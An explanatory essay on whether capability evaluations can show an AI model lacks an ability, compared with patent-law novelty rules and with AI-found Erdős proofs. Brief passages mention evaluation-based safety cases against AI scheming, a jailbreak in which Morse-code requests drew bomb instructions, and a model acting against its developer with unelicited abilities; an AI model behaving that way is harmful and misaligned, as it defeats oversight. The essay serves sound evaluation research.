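# Can an evaluation prove that an AI model lacks a capability? The comparison with prior art in patent law

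## What it takes to show that a model can or cannot do something

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and they look hardest for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Sometimes the model performs a dangerous task during testing, and the developer then knows that it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Deciding whether to release the model is harder when the testers look for a dangerous ability and do not find it, because the developer has to rely on their failure to find it.

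*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, notes that AI regulations and companies' own commitments tie deployment decisions to risk assessments. Several companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Ruling out a capability means concluding, for the purpose of a decision, that a model is below such a threshold.

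### What "can" depends on

Kalamang is a language of New Guinea with so few speakers that AI companies are very unlikely to have had any of it in their training text. Researchers at Google DeepMind put a full grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang into the prompt of Gemini, Google's language model, and it then translated from the language, according to CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of an online textbook from a French AI safety centre. The books did not change the model itself, but a tester who gave a model a Kalamang sentence without them and got nonsense back might well conclude that it cannot translate Kalamang.

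A capability is what a model can do under a stated set of prompts, tools, training and effort, whether or not it usually does it. Elicitation is getting the model to show a capability. Supplying the grammar book was one form of elicitation. Others are drawing a hundred answers and keeping the best, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Testers also build scaffolds, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold for Kalamang might look up each word, have the model write a draft, check the draft against the grammar and send the mistakes back for another try. A demonstration is an observed success at the task that defines the capability. A null result is an evaluation in which the capability did not appear, such as the test that used only the bare sentence.

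Even trivial changes to a prompt can change a test result. CeSIA cites research in which small differences in the format of a prompt's worked examples shifted performance by up to 76 percent, and other work in which relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) changed accuracy by about five percentage points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a measured rate of harmful output always depends on the testing method as well as the model. Changing the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind or the way they sample changes the rate, even though the model stays the same.

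Training is the hardest method to classify because it can either teach a model a capability or uncover one it already had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent when prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent when the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition, a model that translates Kalamang only after fine-tuning lacked the capability beforehand. If the stated set of methods includes fine-tuning, the same model had the capability all along. Neither usage is wrong, but the amount of training matters. Training a model on fifty thousand translated sentences teaches it the language. If the model translates everything else fluently after training on only twenty, the training more probably uncovered an ability that was already there. No sharp line separates the two cases, so a claim about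 a capability has to state how much training it allows.

The same paper counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance over a range of prompts is high enough and stays high enough when the wording changes slightly. This standard would suit a publisher who wants a dependable translator, but it is a poor fit for safety testing because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it.

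### Some method and every method

Once the testers have settled which methods count, the two claims have simple logical forms. Let S be the set of these methods. Each method m in S consists of a prompt, a number of attempts, an amount of further training and sometimes a scaffold. Let r(m) be the rate at which the model succeeds at the task under method m, and let t be the lowest rate that counts as success for the evaluation's purpose.

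- "The model can do it" means that for some m in S, r(m) ≥ t.
- "The model cannot do it" means that for every m in S, r(m) < t.

The rate t is necessary because language models choose their words partly at random. A program that printed words entirely at random would have a tiny chance of producing a perfect translation, but nobody would say it can translate.

"Can" and "cannot" contradict each other, but they require very different evidence. A tester can establish "can" by finding one method in S that works, but establishing "cannot" requires ruling out every method in S. The tester can try them all when S is tiny, such as ten fixed prompts with all randomness switched off. For a release, the set that matters contains every prompt that any user might type, which is too many to test.

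The other way to establish "cannot" is to find a reason that rules out every method in the set. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an example it describes as trivial. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, cannot process audio, and anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude this without trying any prompts. The model takes in only text, and no prompt can change that. Attaching an audio component and training it would fall outside the set of methods that the claim covers.

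A demonstration that a model can do something still holds when S grows, because S still contains the method that worked. A true "cannot" also holds for any smaller set, but not necessarily for a larger one. The tester who used the bare Kalamang sentence may have been right about prompts that contain no grammar book. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft, but CeSIA recounts that a project called Voyager then got it to play with a suitable scaffold and only ordinary queries to the model.

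The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry famous by using it to separate science from other kinds of inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. For example, the law of the conservation of energy can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". Inventors could fail for centuries to build such a machine without proving the law, but one working machine would refute it. "The model cannot translate Kalamang" is the same type of statement, because it means that there is no method by which the model can translate Kalamang.

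By contrast, one example can confirm a claim that something exists, but a limited search cannot refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere. A null result likewise covers only what the testers tried. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output that testers can reproduce bears on whether the model is capable of it under any procedure at all, a question that a null result cannot answer.

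Popper thought that the logic did not settle matters in practice, because scientists still have to decide whether a counter-instance is genuine. A measurement error or a biased observer can produce something that only looks like a refutation. He compared the scientists' decision to a jury's verdict, which the legal system treats as a statement of fact but a later court may quash. Demonstrations in AI evaluations need the same scrutiny. If the dictionary in the prompt included the test sentence with its English translation, the model may have copied the translation, and its success would not be evidence that it can translate a new sentence.

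### Three claims of absence

People who report null results tend to shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the testers did not observe the capability, which is true whenever they kept honest records. CeSIA notes that the model may lack the capability or the test may have failed to bring it out. How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that the test brings out the capability in a model that has it. When a model is given only a sentence of Kalamang, without a grammar book, that probability is low even if the model would do well with one.

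A stronger claim is that the capability is rarer or weaker than some level, for example that the model translates fewer than one sentence in a thousand correctly, or no better than a student after a month of lessons. This claim sets an upper bound, which is the highest rate or level of the capability that the evidence allows at a stated confidence. Supporting it requires both the observations and reasons to think that the tests resemble the situations the bound is meant to cover. Whether the bound is low enough depends partly on the number of requests. If the rate is one in a million, a user who asks once will almost certainly not see the behaviour, but a service that answers a billion such requests should expect it about a thousand times.

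The strongest claim is that the capability is impossible, meaning that no method in the set could bring it out. Failed attempts cannot prove this when there are too many methods to try them all. Proof then requires a reason that rules out every method at once, as there is for GPT-2 and audio.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws comparable distinctions for individual tasks, based on the probability that a model solves a given task with its current parameters and a limited computing budget. If the probability is below a tiny bound, ε, the model practically never solves the task. If it is above a higher bound, δ, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two bounds, the model succeeds occasionally, sometimes by a lucky guess. A tester who sees ten failures in ten attempts has little means of telling whether the probability is below ε or in the lower part of the middle range.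 Even if it is below ε, that result applies only to the model's current parameters, which further training changes.

Developers who rely on null results have to show that a model lacks a capability, not only that it failed a test. They usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* calls this part of the safety case an inability argument. The developer works out which capabilities a model would need to cause the harm and how they depend on one another, chooses tasks that measure them, runs the tasks, and uses the results to estimate the probability that the model has each capability. The argument can fail before anyone runs a test if the developer overlooks a route to the harm that needs different capabilities, or chooses tasks that are poor proxies for the real ones.

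### Lower bounds without upper bounds

The standard statement of the problem is *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They argue that completing a task conclusively shows that a model has the capability, which sets a lower bound on what the model can do. They also argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound, and that more thorough testing of the current kind would not change this.

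Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. Someone may later get more out of the model with a better scaffold, more fine-tuning or a new way of interacting with it. They cite a cybersecurity test on which this happened. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt, as Gemini did with the Kalamang grammar. Suppose a dangerous project needs five skills and a model falls just short on each. It would look safe on five separate tests, yet it might learn what it lacks from documents it reads while working.

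Even the lower bound applies only to a limited range of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. Testers can expect a similar score on more questions from the same set. But real attacks are not drawn from a question set, and the system might do considerably better at them than its score suggests.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. When the danger is misuse by people, the only methods that matter are those that attackers could find and carry out. If testers can try all of these methods and more, and none works, then attackers will fail too. Testers might, for example, use a version of the model that has had no safety training, or fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because attackers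 can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the evaluations of 2024 were far from meeting this standard. They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

Their argument shows that failed tests cannot prove a capability is impossible, but it is weaker against the middle claim, that a capability is below some level. Even though no method is guaranteed to be the best, a null result from a skilled team with months of access and the right to fine-tune should count for more than one from an afternoon of prompting. Barnett and Thiergart write that a null result is not strong evidence "on its own", which leaves room for other evidence to strengthen it.

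*The Singapore Consensus*, first drafted by a committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, reaches the similar but milder conclusion that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. Morse code had been among the possible methods from the start. The word "yet" marks a disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart, who regard the limit as inherent in any evaluation that observes behaviour, while the consensus document treats better elicitation as a research problem on which people can make progress.

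Patent law has long faced the same logical problem. An invention is new only if nothing in the public record already discloses it, and no examiner can read the whole record. Patent offices and courts still grant and cancel patents, using rules about which documents count and how much a document must disclose to defeat a claim.

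## How patent law decides whether an invention is new

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works. If the public already had the invention, it gains nothing from this exchange. *Rethinking Novelty in Patent Law* (Seymore, 2011) points out that the public would also lose something, because the patent would take away knowledge that people were free to use. Patent systems therefore protect only new inventions.

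In the United States, the rule is section 102 of the patent statute. The official text, GovInfo's *Conditions for patentability; novelty*, begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless" and then lists disqualifying events. Because of the word "unless", inventors do not have to prove that their inventions are new. According to *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), a chapter of the manual that US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examiners use when deciding on applications, the Office bears the initial burden, so an examiner who wants to reject an application has to explain why.

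Prior art is everything the law counts as publicly known before the filing date. An invention is not new if someone, anywhere in the world, had already patented it, described it in a printed publication, used it in public, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. Someone else's earlier US patent application also counts, even if it was still unpublished when the inventor filed. Inventors' own disclosures do not count against them if they file within a year of making them.

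British law is similar. Under *Section 2* (2025) of the British patent office's manual, prior art can be of any age and in any language, so a pamphlet printed in Portuguese in 1890 could defeat an application filed in London today. The prior art for an invention is vast but has a fixed boundary, because almost nothing that first becomes public after the filing date counts.

### Every element in one document

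A patent application ends with numbered claims, each defining something the inventor wants to control. Examiners compare the prior art with one claim at a time. They break the claim into its elements and look for a single document, known as a reference, that discloses all of them. If they find one, it anticipates the claim, which then fails for lack of novelty.

Seymore's example is a claim to a paper clip made with titanium and nickel. Only a reference that discloses a paper clip made with both metals will anticipate it. The USPTO, quoting court decisions, also requires the elements to be "arranged or combined in the same way as in the claim". Suppose an inventor claims a lamp with a switch in its base. A magazine article that describes both a lamp with a switch on its cord and a radio with a switch in its base mentions every part, but it does not describe the claimed lamp.

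The order of the logic matters. Let P be the set of prior art documents and C the set of elements in a claim.

- Anticipation: there is some document in P that discloses every element in C, in the claimed arrangement.
- A weaker condition: for every element in C, there is some document in P that discloses it.

Under the weaker condition, each element may come from a different document. Nearly all inventions meet this condition because inventors build new things out of known parts, so meeting it does not by itself show that an invention is old. Patent law considers combinations of documents under a separate test, obviousness. A new invention fails that test if its differences from the prior art would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. An invention is old only if an earlier author did more than point towards it. In the words of a British court, quoted in *Section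 2*, the earlier author must have "planted his flag at the precise destination".

Broad claims are easier to defeat than narrow ones. According to the British manual, an earlier metal coil spring anticipates a claim to "resilient means", because a spring is one kind of resilient thing, but it does not anticipate a claim to a spring made of copper. Similarly, if an AI model writes one working piece of malware, that refutes the claim that it cannot write malware, but it may not refute the narrower claim that it cannot write malware that gets past a particular bank's defences.

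A document that defeats a patent can also disclose less than one that supports it. An applicant has to explain how to make everything the claim covers, but a reference anticipates the claim if it explains how to make a single example.

### One thesis in Freiburg

Leo Hall held a US patent and had applied for a reissue, a procedure for correcting a granted patent. Someone filed a protest against his application and attached a doctoral thesis on a starch-splitting enzyme, which Peter Foldi had written at the University of Freiburg in West Germany. Hall conceded that his claims failed if the thesis counted as a printed publication. To count under the law at the time, the thesis had to have been publicly accessible more than a year before his filing date of February 27, 1979.

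The case depended on when the Freiburg library made the thesis available to readers. Baldwin (1986) describes the evidence in *In re Hall*, his opinion for the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The university awarded Foldi his doctorate on November 2, 1977, and the library received copies two days later. Nobody could produce a record of when the library catalogued them. Erich Will, who ran the library's loan department, wrote that the thesis was "most probably" available for general use around the beginning of December.

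Hall argued that this was too vague, and that one thesis in one university library was too obscure to count. The court rejected both arguments. It accepted the library's normal routine as evidence of how it had handled this thesis. It found that using an approximate date was not unfair to Hall, because early December was well over two months before the cut-off of February 27, 1978, and he had offered no evidence against that date. The court also declined to set a minimum number of copies or libraries for a document to count.

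A single thesis defeated all twenty-five claims in *In re Hall*. Even such conclusive evidence can rest on an inference that is only probable. Nobody disputed the contents of Foldi's thesis, but the court had to estimate from a librarian's account of his routine whether it had become accessible in time. An opponent, rather than the examiner's search, brought the thesis into the case after Hall already had his patent.

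### Documents that nobody could find

Three years later, a case with similar facts had the opposite result. Marshall Cronyn, a chemistry professor at Reed College in Oregon, applied for a patent on a compound that might help to treat cancer. Quimbee's *In re Cronyn* recounts that the examiner rejected the application because three undergraduate theses at the college had anticipated the invention. According to the Federal Circuit's *In re Marshall W. Cronyn* (1989), the Office's appeal board saw "no significant distinction" from Hall's case, but the court disagreed.

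Reed's theses differed in how they were indexed. USPTO's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024) explains that the chemistry library listed them on cards in a shoebox, alphabetically by student name. Each card gave only a name and a title, so a chemist interested in the compound could not have looked it up by subject. The court held that the theses were not accessible to the public.

A document counts as a publication if people interested and skilled in the subject could find it with reasonable diligence. The examiner does not have to show that anyone read it. In one case, researchers pasted fourteen printed slides onto boards and displayed them for about three days across two events. The court counted the slides as a publication although nobody had handed out copies. In another case, the court held that a technical report was not publicly accessible because the university website hosting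 it listed reports only by author or year and had an unreliable keyword search.

Decisions about whether a document was public are sometimes hard to tell apart. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit considered a RadioShack manual that was on a web page with 328 others and that visitors could not find by searching the text. *Prior Art*, a digest of cases by the law firm Klarquist, reports that the court treated the manual as public because the website had organised its manuals by subject.

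These rules make the legal question easier to answer than the factual one. Proving that nobody has ever made an invention would require checking every workshop and notebook in history. To count as new under these rules, the invention only has to be absent from accessible documents. An examiner still cannot search all of them, but a diligent searcher has at least some chance of finding any one of them.

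### Instructions that have to work

A reference that describes an invention anticipates a claim only if it also enables a person of ordinary skill to make the invention without "undue experimentation", a requirement known as enablement. Naming a chemical that does not exist yet is therefore not enough. USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required to Make a Prima Facie Case* (2024) gives the example of a rose breeder whose roses had appeared in colour in catalogues and in an English rose society's annual. The pictures did not defeat his patent, because other breeders could not have reproduced the roses without grafting information that the publications left out. In a later case, publications describing a cotton plant did anticipate the claim, because its seeds had been on sale and growers could raise the plant from them.

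A reference must describe an invention well enough that a skilled reader could have made it, using ordinary knowledge of the field to fill in the gaps. Its writer need not have made the invention, and a reference that describes a drug need not show that the drug works.

In *In re Antor Media Corp.* (2012), the Federal Circuit held that examiners may presume that a reference is enabling. An examiner who finds every element of a claim in a publication can reject the claim without checking whether the publication's instructions work. The applicant, who at first has to prove nothing under the statute, must then produce evidence that the instructions do not work, which may mean proving a negative.

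Courts have had to decide how much failure is enough to prove that negative. In *In re Wiggins* (1973), all attempts to make the compounds by the prior art methods had failed, and this was enough to show that the reference did not work. Sasse, the applicant in a 1980 case, also reported failed attempts, but the examiner pointed to a textbook method that used a copper catalyst, which Sasse had not tried. According to Seymore, the court found that Sasse's failures gave it no persuasive reason to dismiss the textbook's method, and he lost.

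Sasse lost, but an older decision, *In re Hoeksema* (1968), shows that an applicant does not have to try everything. An expert had sworn that he did not believe a published process could be adapted to make the claimed compound. The court accepted his evidence and held that the applicant did not have to show that every known process would fail because, in the USPTO's summary, such a showing "would be practically impossible". The two decisions are compatible if an applicant must rule out a method only when someone has named it and given a reason to think it might work. Testers of an AI model could use a similar rule. They cannot try every prompt, but if a critic points out that they never gave the model a tool that has helped on similar tasks, they should test the model with that tool.

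### The forgotten safe and the unnoticed compound

James Conner, who ran a foundry that made printing plates, built himself a fireproof safe between 1829 and 1832. LexPlug's *Gayler v. Wilder* describes it as a double chest with plaster of Paris between its walls. He kept it in his counting-room, and his foundry workers knew about it. In 1838 it passed to someone else. According to Casebriefs' *Gayler v. Wilder*, there is no evidence that anyone who had it afterwards knew what it was. In 1843 Fitzgerald patented a very similar safe.

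In *Gaylor et al. v. Wilder*, which dates from January 1851, the Supreme Court held that a private and forgotten invention did not defeat Fitzgerald's patent. Lawyers usually spell the name Gayler and often give the year as 1850. The Court treated Fitzgerald like the rediscoverer of a lost art. Conner's safe had existed, but the public had learned nothing from it, and Fitzgerald was the first to give the public the benefit of the idea.

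An earlier invention can defeat a later patent even if nobody noticed it at the time, although a forgotten one cannot. Drug companies have lost valuable patents under this rule. Merrell Dow had an early patent on the antihistamine terfenadine and later patented the acid that forms in the liver after a patient takes the drug. In 1995 Britain's highest court held that the first patent anticipated the second, because anyone who followed its directions and took terfenadine would inevitably produce the acid, whether or not they knew it existed.

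The Federal Circuit came to the same conclusion about loratadine, the allergy drug that Schering sold as Claritin. In *Schering Corp. v. Geneva Pharms., Inc.* (2003), it struck down two claims in a later Schering patent on a compound that patients' bodies make from the drug. Lawyers call this inherent anticipation. A reference can anticipate a claim without mentioning one of its features if that feature is, in the court's words, "necessarily present, or inherent", in what the reference does describe. It is not enough that the feature might be present. *Anticipation by Inherency*, a note on the case by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the rule applies even if no skilled reader would have recognised the feature at the time.

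Pauline Newman, another judge of the Federal Circuit, thought this departed from established law. She dissented when her colleagues refused to rehear *Schering Corp. v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Newman, 2003). She objected that the court had treated the compound as old even though it was unknown to the prior art and a Schering inventor had discovered it, isolated it and worked out its structure.

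A more everyday case makes the majority's position easier to accept. *Section 2* recounts a European dispute over a process for extracting flavour concentrates with fat under pressure, which two cookbook recipes had anticipated. The appeal board considered it irrelevant that a cook frying chicken did not know the leftover oil was a flavour concentrate, since a process that uses the same materials and conditions must give the same product.

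By the time Fitzgerald applied for his patent, no one could have learned from Conner's safe how to build another. The earlier drug patents, by contrast, were public documents, and people who followed them would make the compound even without meaning to. An inherent feature can therefore count as prior art even if no one noticed it, but the directions that produce it must be available to the public.

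"Inevitably" allows for some failures. In a case involving the company Kirin-Amgen, a British court held that an earlier experiment counts if it gives the result on "more than 99 percent of the occasions on which it is conducted". The judge reasoned that patent law "is ultimately concerned with practicality". A safety evaluation would normally require a much lower success rate to count a model as capable. A model that correctly answers a request for a dangerous recipe one time in ten fails the inevitability test by a wide margin, but anyone willing to ask a few dozen times can still get the recipe.

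### Granting patents without proof of novelty

An examiner searches databases of patents and publications for documents that might disclose the invention. USPTO policy requires a record of where the examiner searched and what they found, so that others can see how far the search went. If the examiner ends the search without finding anything that defeats the claim, and the application meets the other requirements, the inventor is entitled to the patent. The examiner has not proved that the invention is new, and the statute does not require such proof.

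The system works because its rules determine which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Morgan Lewis' *PTAB Provides Guidance on Printed Publications as Prior Art* describes how the USPTO's appeal board reached different decisions about the same transcript from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In reviews of granted patents, the board found that the challengers had not shown the transcript to be publicly accessible. But the board accepted it as prior art when an examiner cited it against an inventor named Grillo-López, whose application was still under examination. The transcript was equally easy to find in both proceedings, but the burden of proof differed. According to Finnegan, another law firm, a challenger has to bring evidence of a reasonable likelihood of winning before the board will open a review, while an examiner who has made an initial case can shift the burden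 to the applicant.

Seymore argues that this shifting of burdens goes too far during examination and weakens the presumption of novelty that applicants are supposed to have. He objects mainly to the presumption that references are enabling. He calls it a paradox that an inventor can patent a compound without ever having made it, yet may need months in a laboratory to show that someone else's paper description of the compound would not have worked. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because once someone has made a compound, people tend to overestimate how easy it would have been to make before.

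Companies can exploit the presumption. The Patent Office checks whether an applicant has enabled the compounds in the claims, but not the others mentioned in the application. A company can therefore fill its applications with compounds it has never made to prevent rivals from patenting them later. Seymore cites a patent that discloses at least 10<sup>60</sup> compounds and gives working examples of 39. He would remove the presumptions and reallocate the burden of proof.

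The courts defend the presumption on practical grounds. The Federal Circuit did not want examiners to have to analyse enablement every time an applicant disputed an earlier patent. Examiners also have no laboratory in which to try a synthesis, while applicants often do. When Seymore wrote, the court had settled the point only for earlier patents. A year later, *Antor* extended the presumption to other publications, which moved the law further from his proposal. The presumption still has the drawback he objected to, which is that an untested description can defeat a claim as effectively as a tested one. In AI evaluation, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a report that a model had succeeded at a task when nobody had checked the answer.

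Once the Office grants a patent, courts presume that it is valid. The Supreme Court held in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that anyone who challenges a patent in court has to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. A Canadian company, i4i, had won a verdict that Microsoft Word infringed its patent on a way of editing documents. Microsoft argued that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold the same invention in an older program more than a year before applying for the patent. The program's source code no longer existed, so the dispute depended largely on testimony, and i4i's witnesses said that the program had not contained the invention. Microsoft wanted the jury to decide which account was more likely, since the examiner had never considered the program. The Court required clear and convincing evidence even so, but said that jurors may give extra weight to evidence the examiner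 never saw.

Challengers can also ask the USPTO's board to review a granted patent, where they only need to show that it is more likely than not invalid. The same document might therefore be enough to invalidate a patent before the board but not in court.

In a 1998 study of US patents whose validity the courts had finally decided, John Allison and Mark Lemley found that judges and juries had held 46 percent invalid. These patents are a poor sample of patents in general, because companies challenge a patent when it blocks a valuable product and they think they can defeat it. Settlements distort the sample further, because parties tend to settle cases whose outcome they can predict. The board's results have a similar bias, since it reviews a patent only after a challenger has made a plausible case against it. Courts also invalidate patents for obviousness and other defects, so the share of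 litigated patents found to lack novelty was below 46 percent.

The figure does show that when an examiner finds no fatal defect, this is weak evidence that a well-funded opponent would also find none. Even a lawsuit tests a patent only against the documents and arguments that one opponent presents.

### Patent terms and evaluation terms

The table pairs terms from patent law with terms from AI evaluation. The pairs are hypotheses to test against actual evaluations, and two of them already look doubtful. An applicant gets a patent unless someone finds a reason to refuse it, whereas some AI safety policies require the developer to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Also, a patent examiner searches existing documents, and almost nothing is added to the prior art after the filing date, but people keep inventing new ways to elicit capabilities after an evaluation ends.

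| Patent law | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Claim that an invention is new | Claim that a model lacks a capability |
| Disclosure of every element in one reference | Demonstration of the whole task that defines the capability |
| Enablement: a skilled reader can make the invention | Other testers can reproduce the success |
| Search of the prior art | Elicitation |
| Search that finds no anticipating reference | Null result |
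| Applicant, who benefits if the search finds nothing | Developer, who benefits if the tests find nothing |
| Later challenge with a newly found reference | Later success with better elicitation |

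## AI solutions to Erdős problems and what a success establishes

Mathematicians assessing a newly announced proof face much the same task as a patent examiner, because an earlier paper may already contain it. Since late 2025, proofs from AI models have repeatedly turned out to have been published already. Most of these cases involve the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them in papers and letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) lists 565 as solved and 652 as open in August 2026.

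### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on one of the open problems, and it found a paper with the answer. Scientific American reports that he then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post has since disappeared. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. In a reply that Slashdot's *OpenAI's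 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no paper that solves the problem.

Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Sawhney recalls that the model told him there was a reference, and Bloom objected to Weil's wording, not to the references. The references were correct, and finding them was useful because the person who kept the list had missed them. The episode demonstrated that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature well, whereas Weil had claimed that it could solve problems nobody had solved.

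### Tao's record of AI contributions

Bloom's site then attracted much more attention, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public web page to track what AI had contributed to each problem. In early 2026, Scientific American cited Tao's page in reporting that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old papers.

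Full solutions were much rarer. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) counted eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own by the end of January 2026, and three more that they had partly solved. It also listed three problems (1026, 333 and 281) for which people had announced a new AI-assisted result and then learned that it was already in the literature. The number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose by 82 between January and August, but this does not measure AI solutions, because the site also marks a problem as solved when a person proves it or finds an old proof.

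On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted a proof of problem 333 from GPT-5.2, believing it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In early January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called it a milestone, though he noted that similar results with similar proofs existed and that people had later found earlier solutions in most previous cases.

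Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem 281 in 1980. In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao listed it among the full AI solutions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes him as calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. A user of Bloom's site then noticed that the problem followed immediately from a little-known theorem by Rogers and a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős himself had published in 1936. Erdős had apparently not known of Rogers's theorem when he posed the problem. Tao moved the entry out of the full AI solutions, but he also described the model's proof as "rather different" from the earlier one.

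A patent examiner can reject a claim for lack of novelty only if a single document discloses every element of it. An examiner might not have been able to reject a new solution to problem 281 on that ground, because the old solution combines Rogers's theorem with the 1936 result. Mathematicians are less formal and regard a problem as solved if the answer follows immediately from published results.

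More importantly, an earlier publication defeats a patent application even if the applicant never read it, whereas a model that works out a proof for itself has shown that it can do so even if someone else proved the result in 1936. The earlier paper refutes the claim that the model was first. It matters to the question of capability only because the model may have learned the old proof in training, which is less likely if the model's proof is very different.

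Feng and colleagues, most of whom were outside mathematicians working with Google DeepMind, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Its own checking step discarded most of the answers and left 212. Human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200 of these:

| Verdict | Answers |
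|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended problem | 13 |

Five of the thirteen pointed to a published solution, and three were proofs that the team later found in the literature. The other five appeared to be new, at least for part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell because older papers turned up, not because anyone found mistakes in the proofs. By August, Quanta Magazine was describing the project as having solved four problems and found old solutions to nine.

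The team read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscovered proofs and saw no sign that it had copied the published versions. But logs cannot show what a model learned during training, and the team warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training text without attribution.

### The look-up table

A program could consist only of a table that pairs problems with correct proofs. When a tester enters a problem from the table, the program prints the matching proof, so it scores 100 percent on those problems. If the tester enters anything else, it prints nothing.

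The table shows that two statements can come apart:

- The system produced a correct proof of problem *p*.
- The system can produce correct proofs of problems like *p* when it has no stored proof to repeat.

An observed success establishes the first statement. To establish the second, testers also have to rule out that the system had stored the answer. More successes on problems whose answers are in the same table do not help, since looking up the answers would succeed on those too.

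Some tests have to guard against programs that are close to literal look-up tables. HorizonMath, a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a program could pass just by containing the number, so the test uses a second language model to reject such answers.

Language models can also answer questions that no table could have included in advance, so a stored answer may explain a particular success, but not how the models work in general. Testers can check for a stored answer by changing the problem's conditions, because a stored proof helps little if they change enough. Small changes may not be enough. Aletheia found a correct counterexample for problem 397, but the problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test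 for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Whether a memorized answer counts as a success depends on the capability being tested. If testers want to know whether a model can give a novice a working recipe for a poison, reciting one from memory counts, because the novice gets the recipe either way. Reciting a known proof, however, is no evidence that a model can do original research. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether recall counts.

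### Contamination, human help and mistaken graders

AI researchers call a test contaminated when its answers were in the model's training data. Even a problem listed as open on Bloom's site can be contaminated, because of how the site defines "open". Contamination is a matter of degree. A model may reproduce a complete solution, adapt a close relative of it, or combine known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the proofs for problems 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments, apparently by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. The proof for problem 205 resembles an informal argument that a user had posted on the problem's page.

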